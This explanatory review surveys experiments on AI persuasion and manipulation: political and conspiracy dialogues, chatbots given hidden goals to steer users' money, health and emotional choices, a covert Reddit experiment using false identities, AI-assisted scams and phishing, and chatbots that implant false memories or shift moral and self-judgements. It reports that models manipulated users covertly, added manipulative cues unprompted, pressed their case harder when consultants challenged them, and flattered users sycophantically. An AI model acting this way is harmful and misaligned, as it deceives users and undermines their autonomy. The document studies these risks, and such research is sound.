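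*Just the Facts* tested which features of the conspiracy dialogues made them persuasive. With the usual instructions, conversations with GPT-4 reduced belief by 10.9 points. When the researchers told the model to persuade without evidence or reasoned argument, belief fell by only 3.8 points. Other changes made no detectable difference, including warning participants that the AI would try to change their minds, presenting the chat as a debate, and halving the length of the replies. The experiment could easily have missed effects smaller than about 6 points, so some of these changes may still matter a little.

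Liu and colleagues offer a rival explanation. In their quiz, Claude's advantage was partly associated with its use of words expressing total confidence, such as "absolutely" and "definitely". But in the contest with the debaters, the AI won while using fewer such words than the humans. Both findings may be right. Persuaders in the quiz typed a short note about a trivia question, which left little room for evidence, so a confident tone may have mattered more.

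In the conspiracy trials, persuasion by facts was mostly rational persuasion. The political trials are less reassuring, because the most persuasive settings were often less accurate. When the March 2025 GPT-4o was instructed to use facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. In the most persuasive combinations of model and method, nearly 30% of claims were inaccurate, against 16% on average. Falsehood itself doesn't seem to persuade, since one model was no more convincing when researchers told it to make things up. More likely, a model pushed to produce many claims runs out of accurate ones.

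Participants in the 2026 contests were poor at noticing false claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were false barely correlated (0.05) with people's sense that their partner had lied or made things up. Hardly anyone can weigh 37 claims in a quarter of an hour, so many mostly true statements may weaken a person's reasoning without containing any of the manipulative cues that experimenters count.

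### Does personalisation help?

Researchers disagree about how much more persuasive a chatbot becomes when it has personal information about the user. Francesco Salvi and colleagues, in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), had people debate either GPT-4 or another person. When GPT-4 had its opponent's age, education, politics and similar details, the odds that the opponent moved towards its side were 81% higher than with a human debater. Without those details, GPT-4 was not clearly more persuasive than the humans. Sandra Matz and colleagues, in *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (2024), found that messages ChatGPT tailored to a reader's psychological profile were more effective than untailored ones.

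Hackenburg and colleagues, by contrast, found that personalisation added only 0.43 points on average and never more than 1. They gave the model each person's starting opinion and the reasons for it, and in some versions nine further facts such as age and party. They compared this model with the same kind of chatbot without that information.

Much of the disagreement arises because the teams compared different things. The 81% figure compares a personalised machine with a human, so it includes any advantage the machine would have had without personalisation. Matz's team mostly measured how persuasive people thought a message was, and a one-off message can adapt to its reader only by being personalised in advance. A chatbot adapts as soon as the user replies, even if it has no prior information about them. The 0.43 points therefore measure how much that information adds to a conversation that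 is already responsive.

Differing definitions don't fully explain the gap between the estimates, because Salvi's unpersonalised GPT-4 also held a conversation but was less persuasive than the version given demographic details. But Salvi's experiment had about 900 participants and the British trials had many thousands, so the smaller British estimate is the better guide to how much a list of demographic facts adds.

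Every effective version of the conspiracy intervention in *Just the Facts* answered the believer's own stated reasons, and a single tailored message achieved roughly four fifths of the effect of a full dialogue. No group received good evidence that ignored those reasons, so nobody knows how much the tailoring contributed. None of the conspiracy trials gave the model the personal details a chatbot's memory may hold after six months of nightly use, such as the user's worst fear or the name of a dead husband.

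### When the user pushes back

The chatbots in these trials were instructed to persuade, but a model may argue hard for its own answer without being told to. In *GenAI as a Power Persuader*, Steven Randazzo, Kate Kellogg, Hila Lifshitz and colleagues studied 244 Boston Consulting Group consultants who used GPT-4 for a business problem. Stackpole (2026) reports in *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks* that when consultants challenged an analysis, the model intensified its case instead of reconsidering it, using logic, emotional appeal and claims to credibility. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Validating LLM Output?* describes replies that overwhelmed the consultants with data they had not requested. A similarly high volume of information won the debates, but here the model produced it in response to people who were checking for mistakes.

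The education researcher Stephen Downes notes that the study's model dates from 2023 and questions whether the task had a correct answer. If it had none, a model that defended its analysis was not obviously doing anything wrong. The study is also better evidence of what GPT-4 wrote when challenged than of how far the consultants' opinions moved. Still, it suggests that asking a chatbot whether it is sure is a poor substitute for asking another person.

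### How long the change lasts

| Trial | Effect straight after the chat | Effect later |
|---|---|---|
| Costello and colleagues, 2024 | Belief in a conspiracy theory down about 20% | Still present at two months |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025 | 9 to 12 points for the leading models | 36–42% of GPT-4o's effect left after one month |
| Lin and colleagues, 2025 | About 4 points (US), about 10 (Canada, Poland) | Roughly a third left after more than a month |
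| Liu and colleagues, 2025 | 15 points fewer correct answers when Claude misled | Not measured |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026 | 12.9 points | 1.9 points left after 5 to 10 months |

After a conversation with an AI, people's political opinions return most of the way to where they started. Reductions in conspiracy belief seem to last longer, though the comparison is rough because the follow-ups came at different times. One possible reason is that people can remember a specific answer to a specific piece of evidence, whereas they hear new arguments about a topic like housing policy every week. No trial has tested this explanation.

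The small effect that remained in the last row suggests that some of the change in belief was real, since people who had only told the researchers what they wanted to hear would have had little reason to keep it up for months. Because so little remained, the effect of AI on a person's opinions may depend heavily on how often the conversations happen, and every trial in the table measured only one conversation or a handful.

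Developers have released stronger models since these trials. If persuasiveness depended only on computing power, it would grow slowly, by an estimated 1.6 points for each tenfold increase. Changes in later training could raise it faster, as the gap between the two versions of GPT-4o shows.

### What an average leaves out

An average change in belief can hide large differences between people. In the conspiracy trial, the average change was 13 points, but nearly a quarter of the group changed sides. In the 2026 political contests, 48% of those who had opposed the AI's position ended up supporting it, although those who started near the middle of the scale may have moved only slightly. Daniel Toribio-Flórez, a psychologist quoted by Science Media Centre Spain (2024), warned that the 20% average in the original conspiracy study also concealed large differences in effect.

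Some of the variation between people is noise. In the quiz experiment, individuals went along with Claude on anywhere from 10% to 100% of questions, but each person answered only ten. Luck alone would produce a standard deviation of about 15 percentage points, and the actual figure was 20. So people did differ in how easily Claude swayed them, but by less than the range suggests. We can't tell from an average which people are more easily swayed.

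### Paid volunteers and private users

The trials could overstate what happens in ordinary life. Their participants were paid to sit through a dense political discussion, which few people would do at home. Repeated contact can also make people sceptical. In the quiz, Claude's advantage shrank by about one point with each question, and people who had firmly rejected one of its wrong answers followed it less often afterwards.

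But private use differs from the trials in ways that could make the effect larger. Someone who asks a chatbot whether her sister resents her can't check the reply against what she already knows, as a quiz taker sometimes can. Researchers also chose the topics in most of the trials, and a new opinion on transport policy, for example, would have made little difference to most participants' lives. A private user picks the subject, often because it is painful, and can return to it every night.

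Recruitment narrows the evidence further. Several of these studies dropped people who failed attention checks or a writing test, and *Just the Facts* used software to flag incoherent answers. These are sensible precautions against bots and careless respondents, but they would probably also remove a person in the middle of a manic or psychotic episode.

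## What happens when an AI is given a goal hidden from the user?

In the trials described so far, the AI mostly argued openly, and a wary participant could discount what it wrote. People who ask for advice have less reason to be wary. Ruth, the widow with the insurance money, thinks the chatbot is helping her decide, and doesn't know that the firm told it to favour the annuity. Three experiments have put volunteers in a milder version of her position. On most measures, people moved towards the hidden goal, and instructing the model to use manipulative tactics usually added little to the effect.

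### One-sided advice on policy, money and health

Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested the company's own Gemini 3 Pro in nine studies, with one each on public policy, finance and health in each country (the UK, the US and India). They randomly assigned 10,101 people to one of three conditions. In the first, the system prompt gave the model a hidden goal and told it to pursue that goal with specific manipulative cues. In the second, the prompt gave the model a hidden goal without telling it to use the cues, and told it not to deceive people or invent misinformation. The control group flipped over information cards, which also favoured one side.

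Nobody in these studies talked to a neutral AI, so the results show how much more a slanted conversation sways people than a slanted leaflet does, but not how much worse it is than honest advice.

Participants rated their views from 0 to 100 before and after reading the cards or chatting for at least five exchanges. The policy questions included whether police should use live facial recognition in public places. In finance, people divided an imaginary $1,000 between two fictional funds, one steady and one risky. In health, they chose between two fictional supplements, such as a sleeping tablet that works within 20 minutes but leaves many users groggy and a slower one with few side effects.

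Akbulut and colleagues counted a belief as flipped if a person crossed the midpoint to the side that the AI or the cards favoured. For people who already leaned that way, the belief counted as strengthened if they moved at least half the remaining distance to the end of the scale, for example from 60 to 80. Participants could then act on their view by signing a petition or asking to see an adviser. They could also give up some of their bonus by donating it to a campaign group, staking it on their investment plan or swapping it for a trial supply of the supplement. The percentages below come from the researchers' published counts.

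| Outcome | AI told to manipulate | AI given only a goal | Cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: view flipped | 49% | 46% | 31% |
| Policy: donated | 15% | 15% | 12% |
| Finance: preference flipped | 65% | 62% | 35% |
| Finance: staked the bonus | 62% | 60% | 52% |
| Health: preference flipped | 55% | 41% | 46% |
| Health: paid for a trial | 11% | 10% | 10% |

The AI had its largest effects in finance, where the odds of a flipped preference were more than three times as high after a chat as after reading the cards. It affected spending less than opinions, and the difference in spending was statistically significant only in finance.

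Few participants seem to have felt steered. People who discussed policy or finance with a model that had a hidden goal leaned, on average, towards agreeing that it had given them a balanced and objective perspective (about 3.6 on a scale of 1 to 5). In finance, they also tended to agree that its main priority was helping them make the best decision for themselves. Instructing the model to manipulate hardly lowered these ratings.

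Responses in India differed from those in the UK and US in 22 of 24 comparisons. For example, Indian participants were more willing to commit money in the policy and health studies, although fewer of them strengthened their beliefs. But these comparisons combine participants who chatted with the AI and those who read cards, so they don't show whether the AI was more persuasive in one country than another.

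### Why health came out differently

*Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026), DeepMind's own summary of the research, reports that the AI was least effective on health, which is true only in comparison with the cards. The model instructed to manipulate flipped 55% of health preferences and 49% of policy views.

The health cards flipped 46% of preferences, compared with about a third in the other two subjects, and strengthened 58% of the preferences that already leaned their way, compared with 17% in finance. The researchers had presented the health cards as reviews by members of a focus group, while the finance cards gave analysts' opinions and the policy cards summarised search results. People may find a stranger's story about waking up clear-headed more convincing than an analyst's opinion.

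When the chatbot was given only a goal, participants also rated it less knowledgeable about health (2.8 out of 5) than about finance (4.1) or policy (4.3), and found it more repetitive on health. Akbulut and colleagues suspect that built-in safeguards on medical topics made it stick closely to the information in its prompt. It may also have had little else to say, because the sleeping tablet was invented and had no published research for it to cite, whereas real evidence exists about facial recognition and share performance. If AI persuades mainly by supplying information, as the open trials suggest, an invented product would put it at a disadvantage that it wouldn't have with a real drug. The health results are therefore weak grounds for reassurance.

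### Why more tactics did not mean more persuasion

The researchers looked for eight manipulative cues:

- appeals to fear
- appeals to guilt
- false promises
- false urgency or scarcity
- pressure to conform
- maligning an out-group
- casting doubt on the people and institutions that inform the user
- casting doubt on the user's own perception

A second language model checked every reply in the policy conversations. It found at least one cue in 30.3% of replies when the prompt called for manipulation, and in 8.8% when the prompt gave only a goal.

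So the goal alone led to some manipulation, even when the model was told not to deceive. Conversations with simulated users showed the same pattern, with rates of 64.5% and 22.3%, compared with only 1.9% when the prompt just told the model to help the user decide. The simulated rates are higher throughout, probably because software playing a participant behaves differently from a person.

More than three times as many replies contained cues when the researchers asked for them, but the share of policy views that flipped rose only from 46% to 49%, which could easily be chance. With about 500 people in each group, the study could have missed a real difference of up to about nine points. Across all three subjects, the two AI conditions differed detectably on only three of twelve measures. Those three measures all concerned beliefs, two of them about health, and the AI told to manipulate had the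 larger effect each time. The instruction made no detectable difference to signing petitions, seeking advice or spending money.

Akbulut and colleagues also examined which cues were associated with belief change in individual conversations. People whose chats contained appeals to fear or guilt were less likely to change their beliefs. Belief change was more common in chats where the AI maligned an out-group or cast doubt on other sources. No cue was significantly associated with what people did afterwards.

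The correlation doesn't prove that appeals to fear and guilt fail to persuade. The model may have used them when a participant was already resisting, which would make them look ineffective even if they helped a little. Or people may recognise a guilt trip and resist it, whereas an attack on politicians or the media doesn't make them feel they have to defend themselves. The data can't distinguish between these explanations.

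The randomised comparison avoids this problem because participants were randomly assigned to the manipulative version. The most likely reason it showed so little difference is that most of the persuasion came from something the researchers didn't count. A reply that gave Ruth three real advantages of an annuity but left out the exit charge would contain none of the eight cues, and a model with a hidden goal can select its facts this way in every message.

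Measurement error probably matters too, because noisy cue counts weaken any correlation with outcomes. The model that counted the cues matched human labels on about 95% of clear examples but only 57% of a set of harder cases. Experts who reviewed some of the harder cases agreed only slightly with the model and not at all with laypeople.

A company therefore can't assume that a chatbot is more persuasive because it uses these cues more often. DeepMind now measures both how often a chatbot uses them and how effective it is. King writes that the laboratory has added harmful manipulation, on an exploratory basis, to the dangerous capabilities it tracks, and is looking for an ethical way to test deeply held personal beliefs, where people might be more susceptible. She cautions that behaviour in these experiments does not necessarily predict behaviour outside them.

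### Steering people towards a worse choice

DeepMind's model sometimes argued for the cautious fund, so participants who followed it were not necessarily worse off. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave each decision one good option and three harmful ones. Their 233 participants each worked through three imaginary cases. Some participants helped a user with a fixed budget choose a fitness tracker, a weight-loss medicine and an online clothes shop. The harmful options were a suspiciously cheap product that didn't exist, one that cost more than the budget, and one with subscription fees that would eventually exceed it. Other participants worked through cases about low self-esteem, a quarrel with a close friend and criticism at work, where the harmful options were withdrawing, venting and self-blame.

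Participants rated the options before and after a conversation of at least ten turns with GPT-4o. One group talked to a neutral assistant. For another group, the model's prompt offered it 100 points for steering the user to one specific harmful option, 50 for either of the other two harmful options, and nothing for the good one. A third group talked to the same manipulative agent, with a list of tactics from the psychological literature added to its prompt.

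| Change after the conversation | Neutral | Manipulative | Manipulative, with tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchases: shifted to a harmful option | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
| Purchases: shifted to the good option | 31.7% | 5.3% | 4.4% |
| Emotional problems: shifted to a harmful option | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |
| Emotional problems: shifted to the good option | 28.2% | 11.7% | 13.0% |

(The paper's abstract gives 62.3% and 35.8% for purchases with the manipulative and neutral agents, but the effect sizes it reports fit the figures in the table.)

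These are large effects, although the definition of a harmful shift inflates them somewhat. It includes people who moved from one harmful option to another, so the agents talked fewer than 61% of shoppers out of a good choice. The good option was also the one the researchers thought best for a fictional user, and most people would probably be easier to persuade about a fictional user's fitness tracker than about their own savings.

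The list of tactics made no difference to how often people shifted. In the detailed ratings, the agent with the list had a larger effect on how people rated the purchases, but a smaller one on how they rated the ways to handle emotional problems. Sabour and colleagues conclude that a hidden objective is enough to cause harm. That slightly overstates the result, because the plain manipulative agent was given more than an objective. Its prompt also told it to reason about the user's emotions and consider the vulnerabilities that go with their personality, and included the results of a personality test. The experiment shows that a model with a motive to manipulate doesn't need a list of tactics. DeepMind's goal-only condition, in which the model still outperformed the cards on policy and finance, is a better test of whether a goal alone is enough.

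The agent with the list was mostly pleasant. In the emotional cases, 46% of its replies used what the researchers call pleasure induction, and only 5% used guilt. It used diversion, false urgency and made-up information more often in the purchase cases than in the emotional cases.

Between 76% and 87% of participants called the manipulative agents helpful. Nobody asked them whether the assistant had an ulterior motive, but some said they suspected one. For purchases, 29% of participants said this about the manipulative agent with the list of tactics, compared with 13% for the manipulative agent without the list and none for the neutral agent. The tactics may have made the manipulation easier to notice without making it more effective. In the emotional cases, fewer than 10% said they suspected either manipulative agent, which was not reliably more than for the neutral agent.

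The researchers had good ethical reasons for excluding anyone with a current physical or mental illness. As a result, the participants who received harmful advice about low self-esteem had reported being well.

### Everyday questions with a hidden incentive

In the PUPPET experiment, Shen and colleagues recruited 1,035 adults in the US and UK. Participants picked a topic they might plausibly ask a chatbot about, such as whether to start investing, whether companies can be trusted with personal data, or what to do about loneliness. GPT-4o then advised them over five to ten exchanges.

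In four of the six conditions, the model had a hidden incentive, either harmful or benign, and instructions to use manipulative tactics. For a lonely user, a harmful incentive might be to make the person more dependent on the chatbot, while a benign one might be to offer support that helps them manage without it. In two of these conditions, the model also received a profile of the participant. The other two conditions were controls in which the model had no hidden incentive. Participants rated a related statement from 0 to 100 before and after the chat. For the lonely user, the statement was that AI can provide emotional or mental health support.

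Ratings moved by an average of 15.7 points, combining all six conditions and ignoring direction. Moves up and down largely cancelled out, so the median change was close to zero and the net change was roughly 3 points. Some of the 15.7 points must also be noise, since a person who sets a slider at 62 may well set it at 55 twenty minutes later without having changed her mind.

Comparing the conditions gives better evidence of steering. A harmful incentive doubled the odds that a person would move towards the harmful belief (an odds ratio of 2.01). For example, if 25% of people would have moved that way otherwise, 40% would with the incentive. Individual changes varied widely, with a standard deviation of about 22 points, so some people moved a long way. A smaller repeat with 115 people and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash produced almost the same average movement and spread.

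### Can software tell who has been swayed?

If only a few users change their beliefs a lot, a company would want to identify them. Shen and colleagues first tried automated methods from four earlier projects for detecting manipulation, deception or unethical persuasion in a text. Eight of the nine resulting scores had practically no correlation with how much people's beliefs changed (between −0.05 and 0.04). The ninth, a simple rating of how persuasive the AI had been overall, had a correlation of only 0.14.

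The test was a little unfair to the detectors. Their developers built them to recognise manipulative language, but the experiment used them to predict every change of mind, including changes that followed honest advice. Even a perfect manipulation detector would have done poorly at that. The result still agrees with DeepMind's finding that the number of tactics in a conversation is a bad guide to its effect. A transcript without suspicious wording doesn't show that the user's beliefs stayed the same.

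The researchers then gave four language models the transcript, the statement and the person's starting rating, and asked them to predict the final rating. The predicted shifts correlated with the real ones at 0.38 to 0.46. GPT-4o did best, but its typical error was about 20 points, compared with about 22 for guessing the average shift for everyone. Some of the models' success may have come from the starting rating alone, because a person who starts at 95 has little room to go up.

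Adding each participant's age, income, personality scores and moral values clearly improved the predictions of only one of the four models. All four were least accurate at predicting the effect of benign advice tailored to the person. GPT-4o was most accurate when the advice was both personalised and harmful, perhaps because such advice is easier to recognise. On this evidence, software can roughly guess from a conversation whether it influenced the user, but it can't reliably identify the one user in twenty whose beliefs changed a lot.

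PUPPET measured beliefs only right after the chat, and it avoided extreme or high-stakes subjects by design. Both this experiment and Sabour's used GPT-4o, a 2024 model that much more capable models have since replaced.

### A covert experiment on Reddit

Everyone in these three experiments had agreed to take part in research, even if they learned its real purpose only at the end. Researchers at the University of Zurich did not ask for consent when they posted AI-written comments on r/changemyview between November 2024 and March 2025. On this Reddit forum, which has several million members, people state an opinion and invite others to change it. The researchers' accounts posted more than 1,700 comments under false identities, including those of a rape survivor, a trauma counsellor, and a Black man who opposed the Black Lives Matter movement. For some replies, the researchers first used another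 model to guess the recipient's age, sex and politics from their earlier posts.

On this forum, people award a "delta" to a comment that changes their mind. A draft paper, *Can AI Change Your View?*, reported that AI comments earned deltas at three to six times the rate of human ones, and that no forum user had voiced suspicion that an AI was commenting. The team later agreed not to publish, so the analysis has had little outside scrutiny. The comparison also favours the AI, because many human comments are passing remarks and honest commenters can't invent personal experiences to support their arguments. The result doesn't show how much of the AI's success came from the quality of its writing and how much from its lies.

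The forum's moderators, whose rules prohibited undisclosed AI comments, made the experiment public in April 2025. The university's ethics commission had warned beforehand that the project would be exceptionally challenging and had advised the team to inform participants as far as possible, but its advice wasn't binding. The university gave the lead researcher a formal warning, and Reddit's chief legal officer called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level."

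The researchers replied that asking for consent would have spoiled the test, that they had reviewed every comment before posting it, and that society needs to know what malicious users can already do. Their point about consent has some merit, because people who know they are in a study may argue differently. But the moderators pointed out that OpenAI had tested its models on posts from the same forum without sending the replies to anyone. The people harmed by the secrecy also had no say in it. Someone writing about sexual violence could have been comparing experiences with an AI posing as a survivor. By the standard of process harm, that person would have been wronged even if the AI's comment never earned a delta.

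### Romance scams and phishing

Romance scammers use invented identities for profit. Many operations force trafficked workers to court people by text for weeks before suggesting a fake cryptocurrency investment. For *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) interviewed 145 people with inside knowledge of this business. They found that the operations already used language models widely, and estimated that 87% of the work was routine conversation that a model could take over.

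They also ran a week-long trial in which volunteers exchanged messages with human operators and with an AI. The volunteers trusted the AI more, and 46% complied with a harmless request from it, compared with 18% for the human operators. The trial was small, and complying with a harmless request is much less serious than handing over one's savings. But unlike the laboratory experiments above, the trial allowed a relationship to develop over days. Americans reported losing about $672 million to romance and confidence fraud in 2024, according to the FBI. That figure covers scams with and without AI, and leaves out victims who were too embarrassed to report their losses.

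Phishing takes much less patience, because one click on a link may be enough. In *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, Heiding and Lermen (2025) sent phishing emails written by commercial chatbots to 108 older volunteers, and about 11% fell for one. The test had no younger comparison group, so it does not show that age made people more likely to click. In an earlier experiment by Heiding, Lermen and colleagues with 101 people not chosen for their age, AI-written emails tailored to each recipient had a click rate of 54%, the same as emails by human experts, compared with 12% for generic emails. The emails in the two experiments were too different for a comparison of the age groups.

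Older people often have more to lose from clicking a scam link, whether or not they are more likely to click. In 2024, Americans aged 60 and over reported to the FBI that they had lost nearly $4.9 billion to internet crime, an average of about $33,000 per complaint. Nobody knows how much of that was lost to scams that began with an AI-written message.

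## Can an AI change a person's values, memories or self-image?

In controlled experiments, short conversations with chatbots have produced false memories and shifted people's moral judgements and their ratings of their own character. Biased writing assistants have also shifted users' opinions. The evidence is fairly good for opinions and for memories of small details. It is weaker for moral values and self-image, and none of these experiments shows that a chatbot changed anyone's identity.

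### Moral judgements

In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), Teng, Zhong and colleagues asked 53 healthy young adults, recruited through the University of Hong Kong, to rate eight minor wrongs from 1 (not immoral at all) to 9 (extremely immoral). The acts included a manager promoting a relative who is bad at her job and a teacher hitting a pupil's hand with a ruler for falling asleep. After rating each act, participants talked to a chatbot for five minutes, then rated the act again. For four acts, the chatbot tried to change the participant's rating by discussing the act. For the other four, it chatted about something unrelated, such as whether the participant preferred cats or dogs. Two weeks later, 47 of the participants rated all eight acts again.

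The persuasive chatbot's prompt told it to act as a neutral "dialogue coach" and never to reveal which way it was pushing. If someone's first rating was above 5, the chatbot raised excuses, such as the pressure the wrongdoer was under. If the rating was below 5, the chatbot raised the harm done and the duties neglected.

| Average immorality rating | Before | Straight after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
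| Pushed towards leniency (47 people) | 7.5 | 7.0 | 6.8 |
| Pushed towards strictness (26 people) | 3.2 | 4.4 | 4.7 |
| Unrelated chat (47 people) | 5.6 | 5.5 | 5.4 |

Participants rated the persuasive and neutral chatbots as similarly likable and convincing. Teng and colleagues infer from this that people were unaware of the influence. That is plausible, but they don't report asking participants directly whether they noticed it.

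The immediate effect looks real, but the two-week result is less certain. The chatbot nearly always pushed people towards the middle of the scale, and extreme ratings tend to drift that way anyway when people answer a question again. To check for this drift, the researchers split the control ratings into high and low, and found that neither set had moved straight after the chat. Over the next two weeks, however, the high control ratings fell while the ratings the chatbot had lowered stayed about the same, so the gap between them narrowed. Some of the persuasion may have lasted, but the paper's claim that it grew stronger could easily be a result of this drift.

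The control conversations were about cats, so they also don't show whether five minutes of honest discussion about the manager would make people's judgements more moderate too. And a changed judgement about one manager doesn't necessarily mean a changed value. A participant might decide that the manager was under pressure and still care about fairness as much as before.

### Opinions absorbed while writing

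An AI writing assistant can influence people's opinions without arguing with them. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some had an assistant whose suggestions favoured one side. Their posts and their answers to a later survey leaned towards that side. Most participants didn't notice the bias, according to AIhub's *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (2023). Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, said co-writing "doesn't really feel like I'm being persuaded."

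Naaman's team published a larger study in 2026, with more than 2,500 people in two experiments. Participants wrote short essays on questions such as whether the death penalty should be illegal. Someone who typed "In my view" might see the sentence completed with an argument that executions violate the US Constitution. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* reports that people who saw biased suggestions ended up almost half a point closer to the AI's position, on a scale from 1 to 5, than people who didn't. That is roughly 12 points out of 100, about the same shift as the most persuasive political chatbots achieved in nine minutes of open argument. About three quarters of the people who received suggestions called them reasonable and balanced.

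One possible explanation is that people persuade themselves by writing an opinion down, as students did in the 39-laboratory essay study. But participants who accepted none of the AI's suggestions also changed their views. Because they chose to reject the suggestions and weren't assigned to, they may have differed from the others in ways that affected the result. Still, it seems that reading one side's argument while deciding what to write may be enough to change a person's views. *Reactive Writers* (2026) notes that researchers still don't understand in detail how this influence works. Naaman now writes down his own thoughts before he asks an AI for help.

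Warning people about the bias, whether before or after the writing task, did not counter the shift, Naaman says in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn't just change how you write*.

Warnings have worked better in other settings. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) found that a chatbot discussing policy was less persuasive when people knew it intended to persuade them. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, an experiment with 2,144 Americans, ChatGPT was less able to correct misconceptions about economics after people read that its training data favoured the opposing party. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* reports that people classifying tissue samples with an AI's help were less likely to pick up its biases if they had been told it made mistakes.

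In all three cases, people could treat the AI's output as coming from someone else, but a suggestion that appears halfway through a person's own sentence may be harder to separate from what she already thinks. That can't be the full explanation, because a warning also made no detectable difference in the conspiracy trials, where the chatbot argued openly.

### False memories

Psychologists have known since the 1970s that a leading question can alter what a witness remembers. *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories* (Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a chatbot makes this worse. Two hundred people watched a silent video of an armed robbery, and most of them then answered 25 questions about it, five of which contained a falsehood. One was about a security camera where the robbers "dropped off the car", although they had arrived on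 foot.

Some participants answered these questions in a written survey, and others answered a scripted "police chatbot". A third group answered a chatbot that used a language model and was prompted to agree with them. If a participant confirmed the false detail, this chatbot told them they were correct, elaborated on the detail and praised their attention. A control group skipped the questions. Everyone then took a memory test, and again a week later.

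| False details "remembered" | Straight after | One week later |
|---|---|---|
| Control group | 10.8% | 20.4% |
| Written survey | 21.6% | 29.2% |
| Scripted chatbot | 26.8% | 28.4% |
| Chatbot that agreed and elaborated | 36.4% | 36.8% |

(These are average shares of the five false details. They are not the share of people deceived, as one passage in the paper suggests.)

The scripted chatbot did not produce reliably more false memories than the survey, so just talking to a machine seems to matter little. The agreement and elaboration added about ten percentage points, and a sycophantic chatbot would do both without being told to mislead. People who talked to the agreeing chatbot were about twice as confident in their false memories as the control group. The often-quoted finding that they had three times as many false memories applies only to the first test. A week later the ratio was 1.8,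 because the control group was making more mistakes.

The same laboratory then tested a chatbot that slipped falsehoods into an ordinary discussion (Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2025, *Slip Through the Chat*). In the study, 180 people read an article about Thai elections, drug development or shoplifting. They then read an honest or misleading summary, discussed the article with an honest or misleading chatbot, or, in the control group, did neither. *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation by injecting slight misinformation* (Hedrih, 2026) reports that those who talked to the misleading chatbot had the most false memories and remembered the fewest true points. People who read the misleading summary had only slightly more false memories than the control group, a difference that could be chance, although the study's abstract describes it as an increase. Falsehoods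 therefore seem more likely to create false memories when people discuss them than when they only read them, perhaps because people in a conversation have to respond.

Pictures can have a similar effect. In a third experiment, which the MIT Media Lab summarises, people who saw AI-generated videos made from altered photographs had about twice as many false memories as people who saw the original photographs again.

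All three experiments tested memories of things that meant little to the participants. Some people who talked to the police chatbot may also have trusted its account without forming a memory of their own. The best evidence on personal memories comes from experiments in which human researchers suggested invented childhood events, such as getting lost in a shopping mall. A pooled analysis of eight such studies, cited by Chan and colleagues, found that 30% of participants formed a false memory. The figure rose to 46% when researchers included details from the person's own life, asked the person to imagine the event, and showed no photograph of it. A chatbot with a long memory could easily supply such details, but none of these AI experiments tried to implant a false memory of someone's past.

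Bereaved people may be especially exposed to this risk, because the person who could correct them has died. *Remember You* (2026) describes how people's memories can become mixed with material generated by "deadbots", chatbots that imitate someone who has died. A deadbot imitating Ruth's late husband, Tom, might say that he had always wanted her to buy an annuity. If she later half-remembered Tom telling her this when he was alive, she couldn't ask him whether he had.

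### Self-image

Flattery can raise people's opinion of themselves, at least briefly. In *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, Steve Rathje and colleagues found that short conversations with sycophantic chatbots made people more inclined to think they were better than average on traits such as intelligence and empathy. Participants saw these chatbots as unbiased but saw chatbots that disagreed with them as highly biased.

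A chatbot might also affect people's self-image without commenting on them. In *AI-exhibited Personality Traits Can Shape Human Self-concept through Conversations*, Li, Song and colleagues (2026) asked 92 American adults to rate how well 20 traits described them, from 0 to 100. A randomly chosen half talked to GPT-4o about personal topics, such as what they would do if time and money were no object. The others talked to it about impersonal topics, such as why cats are popular on the internet. Conversations lasted nine minutes on average. To measure the chatbot's apparent personality, the researchers had GPT-4o complete the same questionnaire 100 times and averaged the answers.

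After the personal conversations, people's self-ratings were closer to GPT-4o's profile. The change after impersonal conversations was smaller and could have been due to chance. Of the 46 people who discussed personal topics, 33 said they had noticed no change in how they saw themselves.

The shift was small. Participants differed from the chatbot by an average of about 21 points per trait before the personal conversations and about 19 afterwards. Across the whole experiment, people's second answers differed from their first by about 8 points per trait in either direction, so most of the movement had nothing to do with the chatbot's profile. Participants differed from one another by about 27 points, so they still resembled their earlier selves much more than they resembled each other.

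It is also unclear whether people became more like the chatbot or just felt better about themselves after a pleasant chat. Everyone talked to the same version of GPT-4o, which probably described itself favourably, so either change would have moved them towards its profile. An experiment with several chatbot personalities, including an unattractive one, could separate the two explanations. Direct compliments are unlikely to be the main cause, because fewer than 1% of the exchanges mentioned any of the 20 traits.

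Over a longer period, a chatbot could influence how people interpret their own lives. *Knowing oneself with and through AI* (2025), a philosophy paper, imagines a woman telling Anthropic's Claude about a difficult day at work. If Claude dwells on how brave she was, it gives her an interpretation she might not have reached alone, and she may include it in the story she tells about herself. A friend can do the same, but may also have heard a colleague's side of the story.

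Users' own reports are harder to interpret. *Negotiating Digital Identities with AI Companions* (2026) analysed posts about Character.AI, a service that lets people talk to invented characters. Some users played a "self-insert", a version of themselves with fictional traits added, and many described how they and other users had shaped the chatbot's personality. The posts show people experimenting with identity, but they don't show whether anyone had changed after the chat ended.

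Complaints are also a poor guide to how often AI distorts users' self-image, because people with an inflated view of themselves are probably the least likely to complain about it. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) found that about 0.26% of the ChatGPT users it studied raised concerns about inflated self-importance or a distorted self-image. The grandiose identities in some harmed users' chat logs are far more extreme than any in these experiments.

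### When does a moved rating become a changed identity?

Suppose Ruth rates her own competence at 40 out of 100 before talking to a chatbot and 34 afterwards. She may just be having a bad evening. We could reasonably say her identity had changed if, months later and without the chatbot's prompting, she still saw herself as less competent and had begun to doubt her judgement about her house and her health. The change would also have to affect what she did, for instance if she handed control of her bank accounts to her nephew.

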